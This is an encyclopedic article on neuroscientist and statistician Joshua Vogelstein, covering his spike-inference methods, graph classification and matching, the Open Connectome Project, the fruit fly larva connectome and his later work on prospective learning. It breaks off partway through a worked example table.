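# Joshua Vogelstein: career, the NeuroData lab and the path to learning theory

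## Education, first research and appointments

Joshua T. Vogelstein is an American neuroscientist and statistician, and an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He develops statistical methods for brain data, especially maps of how neurons connect, and in recent years he has also worked on machine learning theory. His best-known project is the wiring map of a fruit fly larva's brain, which he and many collaborators published in *Science* in 2023. He founded the NeuroData lab at Hopkins in 2014 and has directed it since. He is also a venture partner at the investment firm Catalio Capital and, according to its staff page, *Our Team*, a co-founder of the AI company Flourish.

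### Degrees and posts

Vogelstein's CV, on his lab's website, is the fullest record of his career. He studied biomedical engineering at Washington University in St. Louis from 1998 to 2002. He spent the summers of 1998 to 2000 at Johns Hopkins, first in a pathology lab, then in neurosurgery, then as a clinical engineer at the hospital. In the summer of 2001, he was a research assistant to the psychologist Randy O'Reilly in Colorado. His entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, also lists a research assistantship with Daniel Moran at Washington University.

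In 2003 he began a PhD in neuroscience at the Johns Hopkins School of Medicine under Eric Young. Vogelstein's CV, Neurotree and the timeline on his personal website give 2009 as the year he finished, but other accounts give 2010. He also received a master's degree in applied mathematics and statistics from Hopkins in 2009. From December 2009 to January 2011 he was a postdoctoral fellow there with the statistician Carey Priebe, working on the statistics of populations of networks.

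Vogelstein's CV lists no post between January 2011 and August 2012. He co-founded the Open Connectome Project in 2011, and in 2012 Mosaic Investment Partners bought Global Domain Partners, a quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded. A paper he published with Priebe in 2011 still gives his address as the Hopkins applied mathematics department, but this is weak evidence that he still had a job there, because papers often list the address where the work began.

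From August 2012 to August 2014 he was adjunct faculty in computer science at Hopkins and affiliated faculty at Duke University's Kenan Institute for Ethics. Accounts of the Duke role also vary; his CV lists only this affiliation, not a research post in a science department. He was also an "Endeavor Scientist" at the Child Mind Institute in New York from October 2012. Hopkins appointed him assistant professor of biomedical engineering in August 2014 and promoted him to associate professor in February 2022. (*Curriculum Vitae* (Vogelstein, 2024) lists "Associate" for both periods, which looks like an error, since the web version lists "Assistant" for the first.) He holds joint appointments in several other departments, including neuroscience, computer science and biostatistics.

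### Neurons, spikes and graphs

A neuron signals with a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second, and passes the signal to other neurons at contact points called synapses. An electrode records a cell's spikes directly, but an experimenter can hold electrodes on only a few cells at a time. With calcium imaging, a camera can follow the activity of a hundred or more cells at once. The experimenter fills neurons with a dye or protein whose glow changes when calcium binds to it. Calcium enters a neuron after each spike, so the camera can detect activity as a change in glow.

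A connectome is a map of a brain as a graph, meaning a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. The nodes may be neurons joined by synapses, or whole brain regions joined by tracts of fibres. Vogelstein takes the word to mean a complete map at whatever resolution the researcher has chosen. In Brain Inspired's *BI 189 Joshua Vogelstein* (2024), a podcast interview, he distinguished this from the "functional connectome", which researchers estimate from how the activity of different regions rises and falls together. He would rather they called that a correlation matrix, because nobody can look into a brain and see its edges.

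### The thesis: recovering spikes from film

Vogelstein called his thesis *OOPSI*, for optimal optical spike inference. It was about a family of algorithms that use a calcium film to work out when each neuron spiked. This is hard because calcium rises quickly after a spike but takes about a second to drain away, so the glow from one spike runs into the glow from the next. The camera may take only ten or twenty frames a second, and the random arrival of photons adds noise to every frame. At high calcium levels the dye also saturates, so later spikes in a burst add less light than the first.

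Vogelstein, Packer and colleagues (2009), in *Fast non-negative deconvolution for spike train inference from population calcium imaging*, began from a very simple model. Calcium jumps by a fixed amount at each spike and then loses a fixed fraction of its excess in every frame:

C(t) = γ · C(t−1) + n(t)

Here C(t) is the calcium level above rest in frame t, measured in units of the rise caused by one spike, n(t) is the number of spikes in that frame, and γ is the share of this calcium that remains from one frame to the next. The cell's brightness is a multiple of C(t) plus a constant background and random noise. With ten frames a second and a decay time of one second, γ is 0.9. Rearranging the formula gives the number of spikes, n(t) = C(t) − γ · C(t−1). Suppose a neuron spikes in frames 2 and 4.

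| Frame | True spikes | Calcium | Calculation | Recovered spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (start) | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.629 | 1.629 − 0.9 × 1.81 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.4661 | 1.4661 − 0.9 × 1.629 | 0 |

The recovery is perfect because the example has no noise. If the camera reads frame 5 slightly too dark, at 1.529, the same subtraction gives −0.1 spikes in frame 5 and then +0.09 in frame 6, where no spike occurred. A negative spike is meaningless, and the false positive after it only offsets it. The Wiener filter, the best linear method and the standard that Vogelstein and his co-authors wanted to beat, handles noise better than plain subtraction does, but it also permits negative spikes, and its output "rings" in the same way.

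Their remedy was to forbid negative values of n(t). The algorithm looks for the calcium trace that best balances a close fit to the observed brightness against a small number of spikes. Ideally n(t) would also be a whole number, but that would make the search impractical, because even with at most one spike per frame, 100 frames allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. So they allowed fractional values by replacing the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events, with an exponential distribution, which permits any amount from zero upward. The problem then has a single peak, which an algorithm can reach by repeatedly improving its solution. A penalty on values near zero keeps n(t) positive during the search, and the algorithm weakens that penalty in stages until it has little effect.

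The method is fast because each frame's calcium depends directly only on the frame before, so the work in each optimization step grows in proportion to the length of the film. With a general-purpose solver, it would grow with the cube of the length. The tradeoff is that the output contains fractional spikes. A user can set a threshold or treat the height of each spike as a rough measure of confidence.

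Vogelstein and colleagues first tested the method on simulated traces, where it followed the true spikes more closely than the Wiener filter, even when it had to estimate the model's parameters from the trace itself. They then ran 12 experiments on slices of mouse brain in which an electrode and a camera recorded the same cell. They show a typical recording, in which the method again clearly outperformed the Wiener filter, but report no average score across the 12. In one recording they made a cell fire once, twice or three times in quick succession, and the height and width of the inferred events indicated the correct number of spikes. Finally, they filmed 136 neurons for 400 seconds and processed the film in about 40 seconds on a laptop. No electrode recorded those neurons, so this test is good evidence of the method's speed but only suggestive of its accuracy.

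### The slower method

Vogelstein, Watson and colleagues (2009) had published the other main algorithm a few months earlier, in *Spike Inference from Calcium Imaging Using Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*. They wanted the probability of a spike in each frame, with error bars, and a model that could include saturation. The algorithm keeps about 100 "particles", each a guess at the neuron's hidden state: its calcium level and whether it has just spiked. At every frame, it moves the particles forward according to the model and weights each by how well it accounts for the next brightness reading. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, it draws a new set from them. A second pass, backward through the film, uses later readings to revise the earlier guesses.

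In recordings from mouse brain slices with strong saturation, the Wiener filter's estimates shrank over the course of a burst, while the particle method put one spike in each frame where the electrode had recorded one. When the team also gave the algorithm the current injected into the cell, and let the chance of a spike depend on earlier spikes, it located spikes to within about 25 milliseconds, although the camera took a frame only every 100. They used simulations to check how much imaging data the method needs to learn its parameters. The true calcium jump was 5 micromolar. Estimates from recordings with five spikes averaged 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and those from recordings with forty spikes averaged 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The resting calcium level was much harder to estimate. Its true value was also 5, but the five-spike estimates averaged 3.4, with a standard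 deviation of 3.8.

One round of computation with the particle method takes about as long as the recording for each neuron, and the method may need dozens of rounds. Starting from the fast filter's answer reduced the number of rounds from 20 or 25 to between three and five. On a noisy recording, the particle method then identified single spikes that the fast filter had left unclear. However, the fast filter more often works without any adjustment.

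The fast method has remained in use. The calcium imaging package CaImAn offers it as an option, and *Calcium Imaging and the Curse of Negativity*, a 2021 study of such packages, compared it, under the name FOOPSI, with four newer or rival methods on simulated data. It is no longer the most accurate choice. *Visually Driven Neuropil Activity and Information Encoding in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2017) reported a correlation with the true spike rate of 0.64 for its own algorithm and 0.51 for Vogelstein's. The test used one cell and was run by the rival method's inventors, so the size of the gap means little.

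A more serious problem is the model's constant γ. In *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models*, Broussard, Diana and colleagues (2026) measured three widely used fluorescent proteins and found that the glow fades more slowly after heavy use. Methods that assume a constant γ cannot capture this and make systematic errors. The problem that the thesis took on has also not been fully solved. In *High-frequency spike inference with particle Gibbs sampling*, Diana, Sermet and colleagues (2026) still describe accurate timing as lacking for neurons that fire more than 20 times a second. They propose a Monte Carlo method that is more like Vogelstein's slow algorithm than his fast one.

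### Does a fly know calculus?

Vogelstein studied spikes partly to infer neural connectivity, as the rest of his thesis title states. This means working out from the activity of many neurons which of them connect. He told Brain Inspired that in graduate school, while taking a class on statistical pattern recognition, he had also wondered whether one could tell from a fruit fly's connectome if the fly knew calculus. The playful example raises a serious question about what a brain's wiring alone can reveal about what its owner knows or can do.

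The class did not equip him to answer it. Most of the theory taught there treats each observation as a point in Euclidean space, a list of numbers with no built-in relation between them. Height and blood pressure fit this well. In a graph, the measurements are edges, each joining two nodes. Edges that share a node are related, but the list ignores that relation. The list also depends on how the nodes are numbered. For example, if three neurons have a single connection, between the first and the second, the graph written as the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 is (1, 0, 0). Numbering the same neurons in the opposite order gives (0, 0, 1). The Euclidean distance between the two lists is √2, although the network is the same.

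Vogelstein's first paper on networks suggests that some of the existing theory's guarantees still hold if every brain has the same neurons and the researcher knows which is which. The researcher can then validly compare two connectomes entry by entry, although doing so is very wasteful. This is a milder claim than his statement in the interview that "none of the theory applies" to networks.

### A statistical test for a philosophical claim

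That paper came out of the postdoc with Priebe and addresses an old question in the philosophy of mind. *A Modal Logic of Supervenience* (2016) says that one set of properties supervenes on another if fixing the second also fixes the first. For example, the beauty of a painting supervenes on its physical make-up if two physically identical paintings must be equally beautiful. Many philosophers hold that the mind supervenes on the brain in this sense, so that two people with identical brains must have identical thoughts.

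Vogelstein, Vogelstein and Priebe (2009), in *Are mental properties supervenient on brain properties?*, restated this as a claim about prediction. If each randomly drawn person has a brain property b and a mental property m, supervenience means that two people with the same b have the same m with probability 1. Some rule must then exist that predicts m from b without error, so the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any rule could reach, is zero.

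No experiment can confirm a rate of exactly zero. A thousand correct predictions in a row are compatible with an error rate of one in a million, and more data only moves the limit. The authors therefore relaxed the claim. A mental property "ε-supervenes" on a brain property if the lowest possible error rate is below some small number ε, which the researcher picks in advance. This can be tested in four steps:

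1. Collect brains with known mental properties and train a classifier on some of them.
2. Use the classifier to predict the mental property for the brains held back.
3. Count the mistakes.
4. Work out how likely so few mistakes would be if the true error rate were ε. If that is very unlikely, conclude that ε-supervenience holds.

The logic is sound for any classifier, because the best possible classifier does at least as well as the one used. But the authors needed a classifier that approaches the best possible one, whatever the relation between brain and mind, so that the test would eventually succeed whenever the claim is true. They showed that a nearest-neighbour classifier has this property for connectomes on a fixed set of neurons. It finds the training brains whose connection tables differ least from the new one and predicts the mental property most common among them.

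They tried the test on simulated *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long in which the same 279 neurons can be identified from one animal to the next. They used published synapse counts to generate two groups of artificial worms that differed only in the connections thought to govern the response to odours. After training on 180 worms from each group, the classifier got 57 of 1,000 new worms wrong. An error rate of 10%, the value set for ε, would have produced about 100 mistakes, give or take nine or ten. The difference is easily large enough to conclude, at the 99% confidence level they had chosen, that behaviour ε-supervenes on wiring in this artificial population.

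The result shows that the test is workable, but it is not evidence about real minds, because the authors built the dependence into the data. The test also requires independent samples, accurate connectomes and a clean measurement of the mental property. These conditions are hard to meet, and the authors concede that people influence one another and that psychiatric diagnoses are noisy. A failed test is inconclusive, because the classifier may need more data and no one can say in advance how much. The authors therefore accept that even ε-supervenience is not falsifiable in Karl Popper's sense. A philosopher could add that the original claim is about what is possible at all, while the test covers only the population that supplied the brains. Within those limits, the test gives the calculus question a definite form, with knowing calculus as m and the connectome as b.

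### Signal subgraphs

To keep its guarantee, the nearest-neighbour classifier gives weight to every connection, including those that carry no information about the behaviour. A table of directed connections among 279 neurons, self-connections included, has 77,841 entries, and only those in the odour circuit are informative. The rest add noise to every comparison. The authors remarked that they could have built a better classifier for these particular worms, but had insisted on one that works for any relation between brain and behaviour.

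A more practical approach is to find the informative edges first. Vogelstein and Priebe called these the signal subgraph, the set of edges whose probability differs between the two groups. In *Graph Classification Using Signal-Subgraphs* (2013), written with William Gray Roncal and R. Jacob Vogelstein, they estimated this set from training data and ignored all other edges when classifying a new brain. One version of the method assumes that the informative edges cluster around a few nodes, so it uses structure that is lost in a plain list of numbers. They applied the method to human connectomes made from MRI scans, with brain regions as nodes, and predicted each person's sex better than the general-purpose methods they compared it with. They were more cautious about which edges it identified, because with so few brains a classifier can predict well and still pick out the wrong connections.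 This matters to a neuroscientist who wants to know where the difference lies. In 2024, Vogelstein and Priebe published a new screening method for finding signal subgraphs.

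## The Open Connectome Project, the NeuroData lab and the fruit fly larva's brain

Vogelstein's first methods for comparing connectomes had little data to work with. In 2011 the roundworm *C. elegans* was still the only animal with a complete map of its neurons and synapses. Electron microscopes could show the synapses of larger brains, but the images were hard to store and share, and tracing neurons through them was slow. To map tissue this way, a lab cuts it into very thin slices, photographs each one and stacks the images into a three-dimensional volume. Burns, Lillaney and colleagues reported in *The Open Connectome Project Data Cluster* (2013) that such microscopes were producing more than a terabyte of data a day, too much for a lab's own workstations.

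### A public store for brain images

The Open Connectome Project, which Vogelstein co-founded in 2011, gave labs storage and analysis tools in return for images, which it made public. Labs could keep the results of their analyses private. The project followed the model of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which had done the same for astronomy. Vogelstein's partners included his brother, R. Jacob Vogelstein, of Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), and the Hopkins computer scientist Randal Burns. The contribution statement in *An automated images-to-graphs framework for high resolution connectomics* credits Burns, Joshua Vogelstein and four colleagues with building the system.

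Its core was a database that could quickly return any small region of a huge volume. The team cut each volume into blocks of about 262,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and numbered the blocks so that neighbours in the brain were usually neighbours on the disk. To number a block, the system writes its coordinates in binary and interleaves the digits. In two dimensions, the block in row 3 (binary 11) and column 2 (binary 10) becomes 1110, or 14. Blocks 12 to 15 form a square, which a disk can read in a single pass. A second database, aligned with the images, recorded what people or programs had found at each location, such as a synapse or part of a neuron.

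By 2013 the project held more than 50 data sets, totalling over 75 terabytes. The team ran 20 copies of a synapse-finding program on images of mouse visual cortex, and in under three days it marked more than 19 million possible synapses. The researchers who collected those images had spent 270 person-days tracing 10 neurons and 245 synapses by hand. Burns and his co-authors had not yet measured how many of the 19 million detections were correct, and they presented the demonstration as notable only for its scale. A list of synapses is also far from a connectome, because it does not show which neurons they join.

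### The NeuroData lab

NeuroData, which Vogelstein founded in 2014, develops statistical and machine learning methods for large biomedical data sets and releases them as open software. Its early funders included the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (through a Transformative Research Award). Microsoft Research has also supported it.

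The Open Connectome Project was the lab's first big effort. In *A Community-Developed Open-Source Computational Ecosystem for Big Neuro Data*, Burns, Perlman and colleagues (2018) wrote that the original software served the lab's collaborators from 2011 to 2015, but that technology changed and the data grew until the academic developers were overwhelmed. In *NeuroData*, a set of slides for a talk, Vogelstein wrote that the lab had set out to "revolutionize data management" and had "mixed results".

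The 2018 paper, which appeared in *Nature Methods*, describes what the lab did instead. It moved the data to a commercial cloud, used other groups' open software wherever it could and wrote only the missing parts. The main tools were:

- bossDB, a cloud database for brain images. APL developed it from the Open Connectome Project's design, with money from the US intelligence research agency IARPA.
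- NDViz, a viewer that runs in a web browser. The lab made it by extending Google's Neuroglancer to show several kinds of image at once.
- NDReg, which warps a brain image to fit a standard atlas, so that a user can see which region each point belongs to. It could align a multi-terabyte image in under an hour on a workstation.
- Render, an existing program that stores the instructions for assembling a volume, not just the finished product. The lab adapted it to the cloud.

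The public collection had grown to about 140 trillion voxels from 23 publications, covering worms, flies, fish, rodents and humans. One set of fly images made up almost two-fifths of it. The paper calls the collection the world's largest and most diverse public neuroscience repository but doesn't compare it with any other. According to Vogelstein, APL absorbed the Open Connectome Project in 2020. In 2018 he co-founded Gigantum, a cloud platform for big data, which Nvidia bought in 2022.

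### Matching two graphs

Researchers can compare *C. elegans* connectomes entry by entry because each neuron in one worm has a known counterpart in another. Most brains lack this correspondence, so researchers use graph matching to try to recover it from the connections alone. Two graphs of 279 neurons can be paired in more than 10⁵⁶⁰ ways, which is too many to check. Vogelstein, Conroy and colleagues proposed a faster method, the Fast Approximate Quadratic (FAQ) algorithm, in *Fast Approximate Quadratic Programming for Graph Matching* (2015).

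Let A and B be the connection tables of the two graphs, with a 1 wherever the row's neuron connects to the column's neuron and a 0 elsewhere. A pairing is a table P with a single 1 in each row and each column, which mathematicians call a permutation matrix. PBPᵀ is then B with its neurons renumbered to match A, and the goal is to

minimize ‖A − PBPᵀ‖²

For tables of 0s and 1s, this is the number of entries where the two graphs differ. Renumbering does not change how many connections a graph has, so minimizing the differences is the same as maximizing the number of connections the two graphs share, which is trace(APBᵀPᵀ).

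The difficulty is that P must jump from one pairing to another, with nothing in between. FAQ relaxes this rule. It allows any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, known as a doubly stochastic matrix. An entry of 0.5 then means, roughly, that two neurons are half matched. This lets the algorithm improve P gradually:

1. Start with every entry equal to 1/n, where n is the number of neurons, so that no pair has an advantage.
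2. Score every possible pair with the table APBᵀ + AᵀPB. Two neurons score highly if their targets already match each other well under P, and likewise the neurons that send them signals.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing Q with the highest total score. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, does this exactly.
4. Move P toward Q. The new table is (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the value between 0 and 1 that lines up the most connections.
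5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until P barely changes or the algorithm reaches a set limit. Then use the Hungarian algorithm again to project P back onto the permutation matrices, by choosing the pairing that agrees with it best.

Suppose that three neurons on the left side of a brain form a chain, L1 → L2 → L3, and three on the right form the chain R3 → R1 → R2. Every entry of P starts at 1/3. The scores from step 2, multiplied by 3 to make them whole numbers, are:

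| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| L3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

L2 and R1 score 2 because both send a connection and both receive one. Of the six possible pairings, the best is L1–R3, L2–R1 and L3–R2, with a total score of 4. As P moves toward this pairing, the number of connections that line up is (4 + 4α + 10α²)/9, which rises from 0.44 at α = 0 to 2 at α = 1. The algorithm therefore takes the full step and finds the right pairing, and the projection leaves P unchanged. In a larger graph, P may stop part of the way toward Q, and later rounds can use earlier estimates of how each neuron's neighbours match.

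Some rival methods relax a different form of the same objective, ‖AP − PB‖². This form is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, but the best relaxed solution may be useless. If every neuron has the same number of connections, for example, the starting table of equal entries can already be optimal. FAQ's version has many local optima, so the starting point matters. But Vogelstein and his co-authors proved that for a graph without symmetries matched to itself, the correct pairing is the only best solution even after FAQ's relaxation.

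They tested FAQ on 137 standard benchmark problems. It found a better solution than all four rival algorithms on about 94% of them, and it was faster and more accurate than PATH, a leading convex method, on 80%. Two of the other rivals generally ran faster but were much less accurate. On the 16 problems considered hard in earlier papers, FAQ's solutions were often well above the optimum. For one of these, the lowest possible objective value was 9,896, and a single run reached 19,086. The best of 100 runs from different starting points found the optimum. Three runs were enough to beat the rivals on all 16.

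The team then shuffled the labels of the *C. elegans* connectome 1,000 times and matched each shuffled copy to the original. FAQ correctly placed all 279 neurons every time, and the other methods never did. This is an easier problem than matching two real brains, whose connections differ. FAQ is also slow on large brains, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. The team estimated that matching 100,000 neurons would take about 20 years on a laptop. A fly larva has about 1,500 on each side of its brain, well within what FAQ can handle.

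### The larva's connectome

The larva of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a brain small enough to map, but it can learn, remember and choose between actions. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. Of these neurons, 2,536 belong to the brain and 480 bring signals into it.

The images came from an earlier study of a six-hour-old female and show 4,841 slices, each 50 nanometres thick. Many people traced neurons by hand in CATMAID, a shared program for annotating images, starting from each cell body and following every branch to its end. Earlier studies had already covered about a thousand of the brain's neurons, and the team traced the remaining 1,507. The work took 12 years, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. The team followed over 99% of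 the neurons to completion but could link only 75% of the synaptic sites in the brain to a neuron. Most of the rest lie on small fragments of dendrites, the branches on which neurons usually receive signals.

Graph matching helped the team find errors. Most neurons in a fly's brain have a mirror-image partner on the other side. The researchers gave 406 known pairs to a version of FAQ, ran it 50 times from random starting points and ranked the candidate pairs by how often it matched them. They checked the candidates by eye, added the good ones to the known pairs and repeated this, eventually pairing 93% of the brain's neurons. Where partners had different connections, a tracer might have missed a branch, so the team proofread those neurons again. To test the result, they fully proofread ten randomly chosen neurons and found that 74% of the connections did not change. Most of the others gained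 a few synapses. This approach could make the two sides look more alike than they are, because it is better at finding errors that make them differ.

About two-thirds of the synapses ran from an axon, a neuron's output branch, to a dendrite, which is the textbook arrangement. Another quarter ran from axon to axon, and the rest started from dendrites. The team grouped the neurons by their connections alone and got 93 types. Neurons of the same type usually had similar shapes.

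Signals from the senses can reach every output neuron in three steps or fewer, but most output neurons also receive them by longer routes. To follow these routes, the team simulated signals that had a 5% chance of crossing each synapse, so a connection with five synapses passed a signal on about 23% of the time. They found that 41% of the brain's neurons get signals back from neurons they influence. The dopamine neurons that drive learning were among those with the most feedback, with an average of 57% of the neurons they reached sending signals back.

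Winding and colleagues compared the shortcuts between short and long routes to those in deep learning systems such as residual networks, where some connections skip layers. The resemblance is only in the wiring, and their simulation cannot show that a larva computes in the same way because it does not distinguish connections that excite their targets from those that inhibit them. Vogelstein's group later tested the idea more directly by building an artificial network, the Biological Processing Unit, from this connectome.

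### Who did what, and what was first

According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Complete synaptic-resolution connectome of an insect larval brain*, the groups of Marta Zlatic and Albert Cardona in Cambridge led the project, in collaboration with Vogelstein. The Hopkins contribution seems to have been mainly statistical. The pairing relied on FAQ and on extensions by Priebe's group, and the clustering used methods that Priebe and Vogelstein had helped develop. Benjamin Pedigo, the second author, worked in Vogelstein's department and published analysis code under NeuroData's name. Vogelstein, Priebe and Zlatic had already worked together on a 2014 *Science* paper about links between neurons and behaviour.

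Vogelstein describes himself as a co-senior author. He is one of four authors marked with an asterisk, which usually indicates a corresponding author. But in the CV of the first author, Winding, only Zlatic and Cardona have the mark that appears to stand for shared senior authorship.

Vogelstein's website also calls the map the "first brain connectome ever published in Science". This claim may be only about the journal. Researchers had already mapped the connectomes of *C. elegans* in 1986, the tadpole larva of a sea squirt in 2016 and the larva of a marine worm in 2020. Each of these animals had at most several hundred brain neurons. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues had also mapped a large part of the adult fly's brain in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020). The 2023 map was the first of a whole insect brain, and the largest complete brain map at the time.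 Axios' *Maggot brain map provides clues about learning* (2023) wrongly called it a complete nervous system. The images included the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, but the team had traced only part of it.

Other groups have since mapped the adult fly's whole brain. In June 2026, AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* reported a map that joins the adult brain to the nerve cord, so researchers can follow signals between the brain and the body.

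### Statistics from a single brain

Only one larval brain had been mapped, so nobody could say how much connectomes vary between animals. Pedigo, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry*, instead asked whether the brain's two halves differed by more than chance would explain. They treated the halves as separate networks and ignored connections between them, which left 1,506 neurons and 2,266,530 possible connections on each side. They compared connection probabilities rather than individual connections, so they did not need to know which neurons on the left corresponded to which on the right.

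The simplest definition of symmetry is that any two neurons are equally likely to connect on either side:

p(L) = p(R)

The observed densities were about 1.6% on the left and 1.7% on the right. If the true densities were equal, the probability of a gap this large would be less than 10⁻²³, so the authors rejected this definition. The gap is modest, with about 7% fewer connections on the left, but millions of possible connections make even small gaps detectable. The calculation assumes that connections form independently, and it applies only to this larva. The authors could not tell whether the left side had developed more slowly, the tracers had missed more there, or something else had caused the difference.

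Their second definition allows different kinds of neurons to connect at different rates. They sorted the neurons into 18 groups and let B be the table of connection probabilities between groups. Symmetry then means that

B(L) = B(R)

They ran 285 tests, one for each pair of groups with any connections to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 would come out positive by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Seven differences remained, and the overall p-value was below 10⁻⁷, so the two sides differed under this definition too. All seven connection rates were higher on the right, so the right side might simply be a denser version of the left.

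To check this, they tested a third definition:

B(L) = c · B(R)

Here c is 0.93, the ratio of the two overall densities. All seven differences disappeared, but two new ones appeared. Both involved the outputs of Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells and other stimuli in the larva's learning centre. The second test had found no difference in these connections, which suggests that they were not sparser on the left, as connections generally were. So the scaled definition describes most of the brain well, except for the Kenyon cell outputs.

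The brain also fit an adjusted definition of symmetry when the researchers removed certain connections based on their strength. This is consistent with the original map, in which most connections of one or two synapses appeared on only one side, while more than 95% of those with at least ten appeared on both. Winding and colleagues could not tell whether the weak connections differed because of tracing errors or chance variation as the brain developed.

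## From lifelong learning to prospective learning

While work on the larva's brain continued, Vogelstein took up the theory of how machines learn. His CV lists the steps with dates but no reasons. The first was "Lifelong Learning Forests", a DARPA grant that ran from November 2017 to October 2021 and brought his lab about $1.8 million, with him as principal investigator. Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, means learning a series of tasks while maintaining, and ideally improving, performance on earlier ones. Neural networks tend to do this badly because training on a new task overwrites what they learned from the old one. The grant funded a method based on decision forests, large sets of decision trees that vote on each answer. Over the same period, Vogelstein's lab processed brain images for a second DARPA project, on continual learning in the brain, led by the neuroscientist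 Andreas Tolias.

In April 2020 Vogelstein, Jayanta Dey and colleagues posted a paper on a method that trains a new forest or network on each task, keeps all the old ones and combines their outputs for every task. Learning a new task can therefore improve performance on related older ones. A journal published the work in 2025 as *Simple Lifelong Learning Machines*.

Later in 2020, Vogelstein became a co-investigator on two National Science Foundation grants. René Vidal, then at Hopkins, led the first, which funded work on a mathematical theory of why deep networks succeed and where they fail. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the second, which paid for meetings and workshops to plan an AI institute and ended in July 2022. In 2021, Vogelstein and several colleagues proposed a theory of out-of-distribution learning, in which a model learns from data produced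 by one process and is then applied to data produced by another.

### When the wrong data helps

Ashwin De Silva joined the lab as a PhD student in August 2021. He and Rahul Ramesh of the University of Pennsylvania are joint first authors on the two main papers that followed. Vogelstein and Pratik Chaudhari are joint senior authors on both. Chaudhari, a machine learning researcher at Pennsylvania, had already developed a continual learning method with Ramesh.

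In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when data from another process gets into a training set unnoticed. They found that the same kind of stray data can help in small amounts and hurt in large ones. This is surprising because one would expect more of it to help if it resembles the target data and to hurt if it does not.

Their simplest case has two classes and a single measurement. In the target data, the classes form bell curves centred at −μ and μ, so the best threshold between them is 0. In the stray data, both curves lie further to the right by a distance Δ. The learner gets n target samples and m stray ones, cannot tell them apart, and puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages. If the classes are equally common and each curve has standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the threshold is

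(mΔ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m)

The first term is bias, because the stray samples shift the threshold to the right. The second is variance, the error from having few samples. Every extra sample reduces it, even a stray one. This example uses n = 100, Δ = 1.6 and an illustrative σ = 10.

| Stray samples (m) | Bias term | Variance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
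| 64 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.47 |

A few stray samples help because the bias term is squared and starts out very small. With more than about 64 stray samples, the learner would do better with none. For the same n and Δ, De Silva and his co-authors found the lowest classification error at m = 28. When the shift was small enough, more stray data always helped.

They saw the same pattern in neural networks trained on images. One network had to tell birds from cats, and the stray data were similar pictures that the team had rotated. Slightly rotated pictures always helped. A few pictures rotated by 60 or 135 degrees also helped, but with 20 of them for every upright one, the network did worse than it had with fewer. The effect is not universal, since pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, steadily improved performance on a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, though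 more slowly than extra CIFAR-10 pictures did. The effect also weakened as the number of target samples grew, which fits the formula because more target samples leave less variance to remove.

Pre-training the network and artificially varying the images did not prevent the harm. Weighting the stray samples appropriately prevented it, but this requires knowing which samples are stray, and the authors acknowledged that the method has limited practical use.

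### The manifesto

By then Vogelstein was already part of a much larger group, the Future Learning Collective, which had 63 members, mostly from Hopkins, and included Chaudhari. In January 2022, The Future Learning Collective (2022) argued in *Prospective Learning* that most research on brains and machines assumes the future will be like the past. Vogelstein, Kording and the neuroscientist Timothy Verstynen of Carnegie Mellon University were the corresponding authors. Kording's planning grant and DARPA helped pay for the work.

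The collective also criticized out-of-distribution learning, which has a training set and a test set but no notion of time. A learner has no reason to remember or explore if the theory includes no later time when doing so could help. They named four abilities that learning for the future requires: retaining what will be useful later (continual learning), narrowing the search with built-in assumptions (constraints), seeking information as well as reward (curiosity), and working out what causes what (causal estimation). Much of their evidence came from animals. Western scrub jays, for example, stop hiding food in places where the weather spoils it or competitors steal it.

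This was more a research programme than a theory, because the authors wrote down a quantity that a prospective learner should minimize but did not prove that any learner could do so. In a shorter version for a 2023 conference, The Future Learning Collective narrowed the question to when a learner can predict how its tasks will change. They conjectured that some sequences of tasks are beyond standard learning theory but still predictable enough to learn, while others are too complicated for any learner.

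### A rule for every future moment

The standard theory is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A problem is PAC learnable if a learner with enough samples will, with high probability, find a rule almost as good as the best one available. The theory assumes that training data and future data come independently from one fixed distribution.

Suppose instead that a mouse faces two doors, and each day a lamp lights one of them at random. On odd days the food is behind the lit door, and on even days it is behind the dark one.

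| Day | Lit door | Food | Rule: always the lit door | Rule: lit on odd days, dark on even days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | correct | correct |
| 2 | left | right | wrong | correct |
| 3 | right | right | correct | correct |
| 4 | right | left | wrong | correct |

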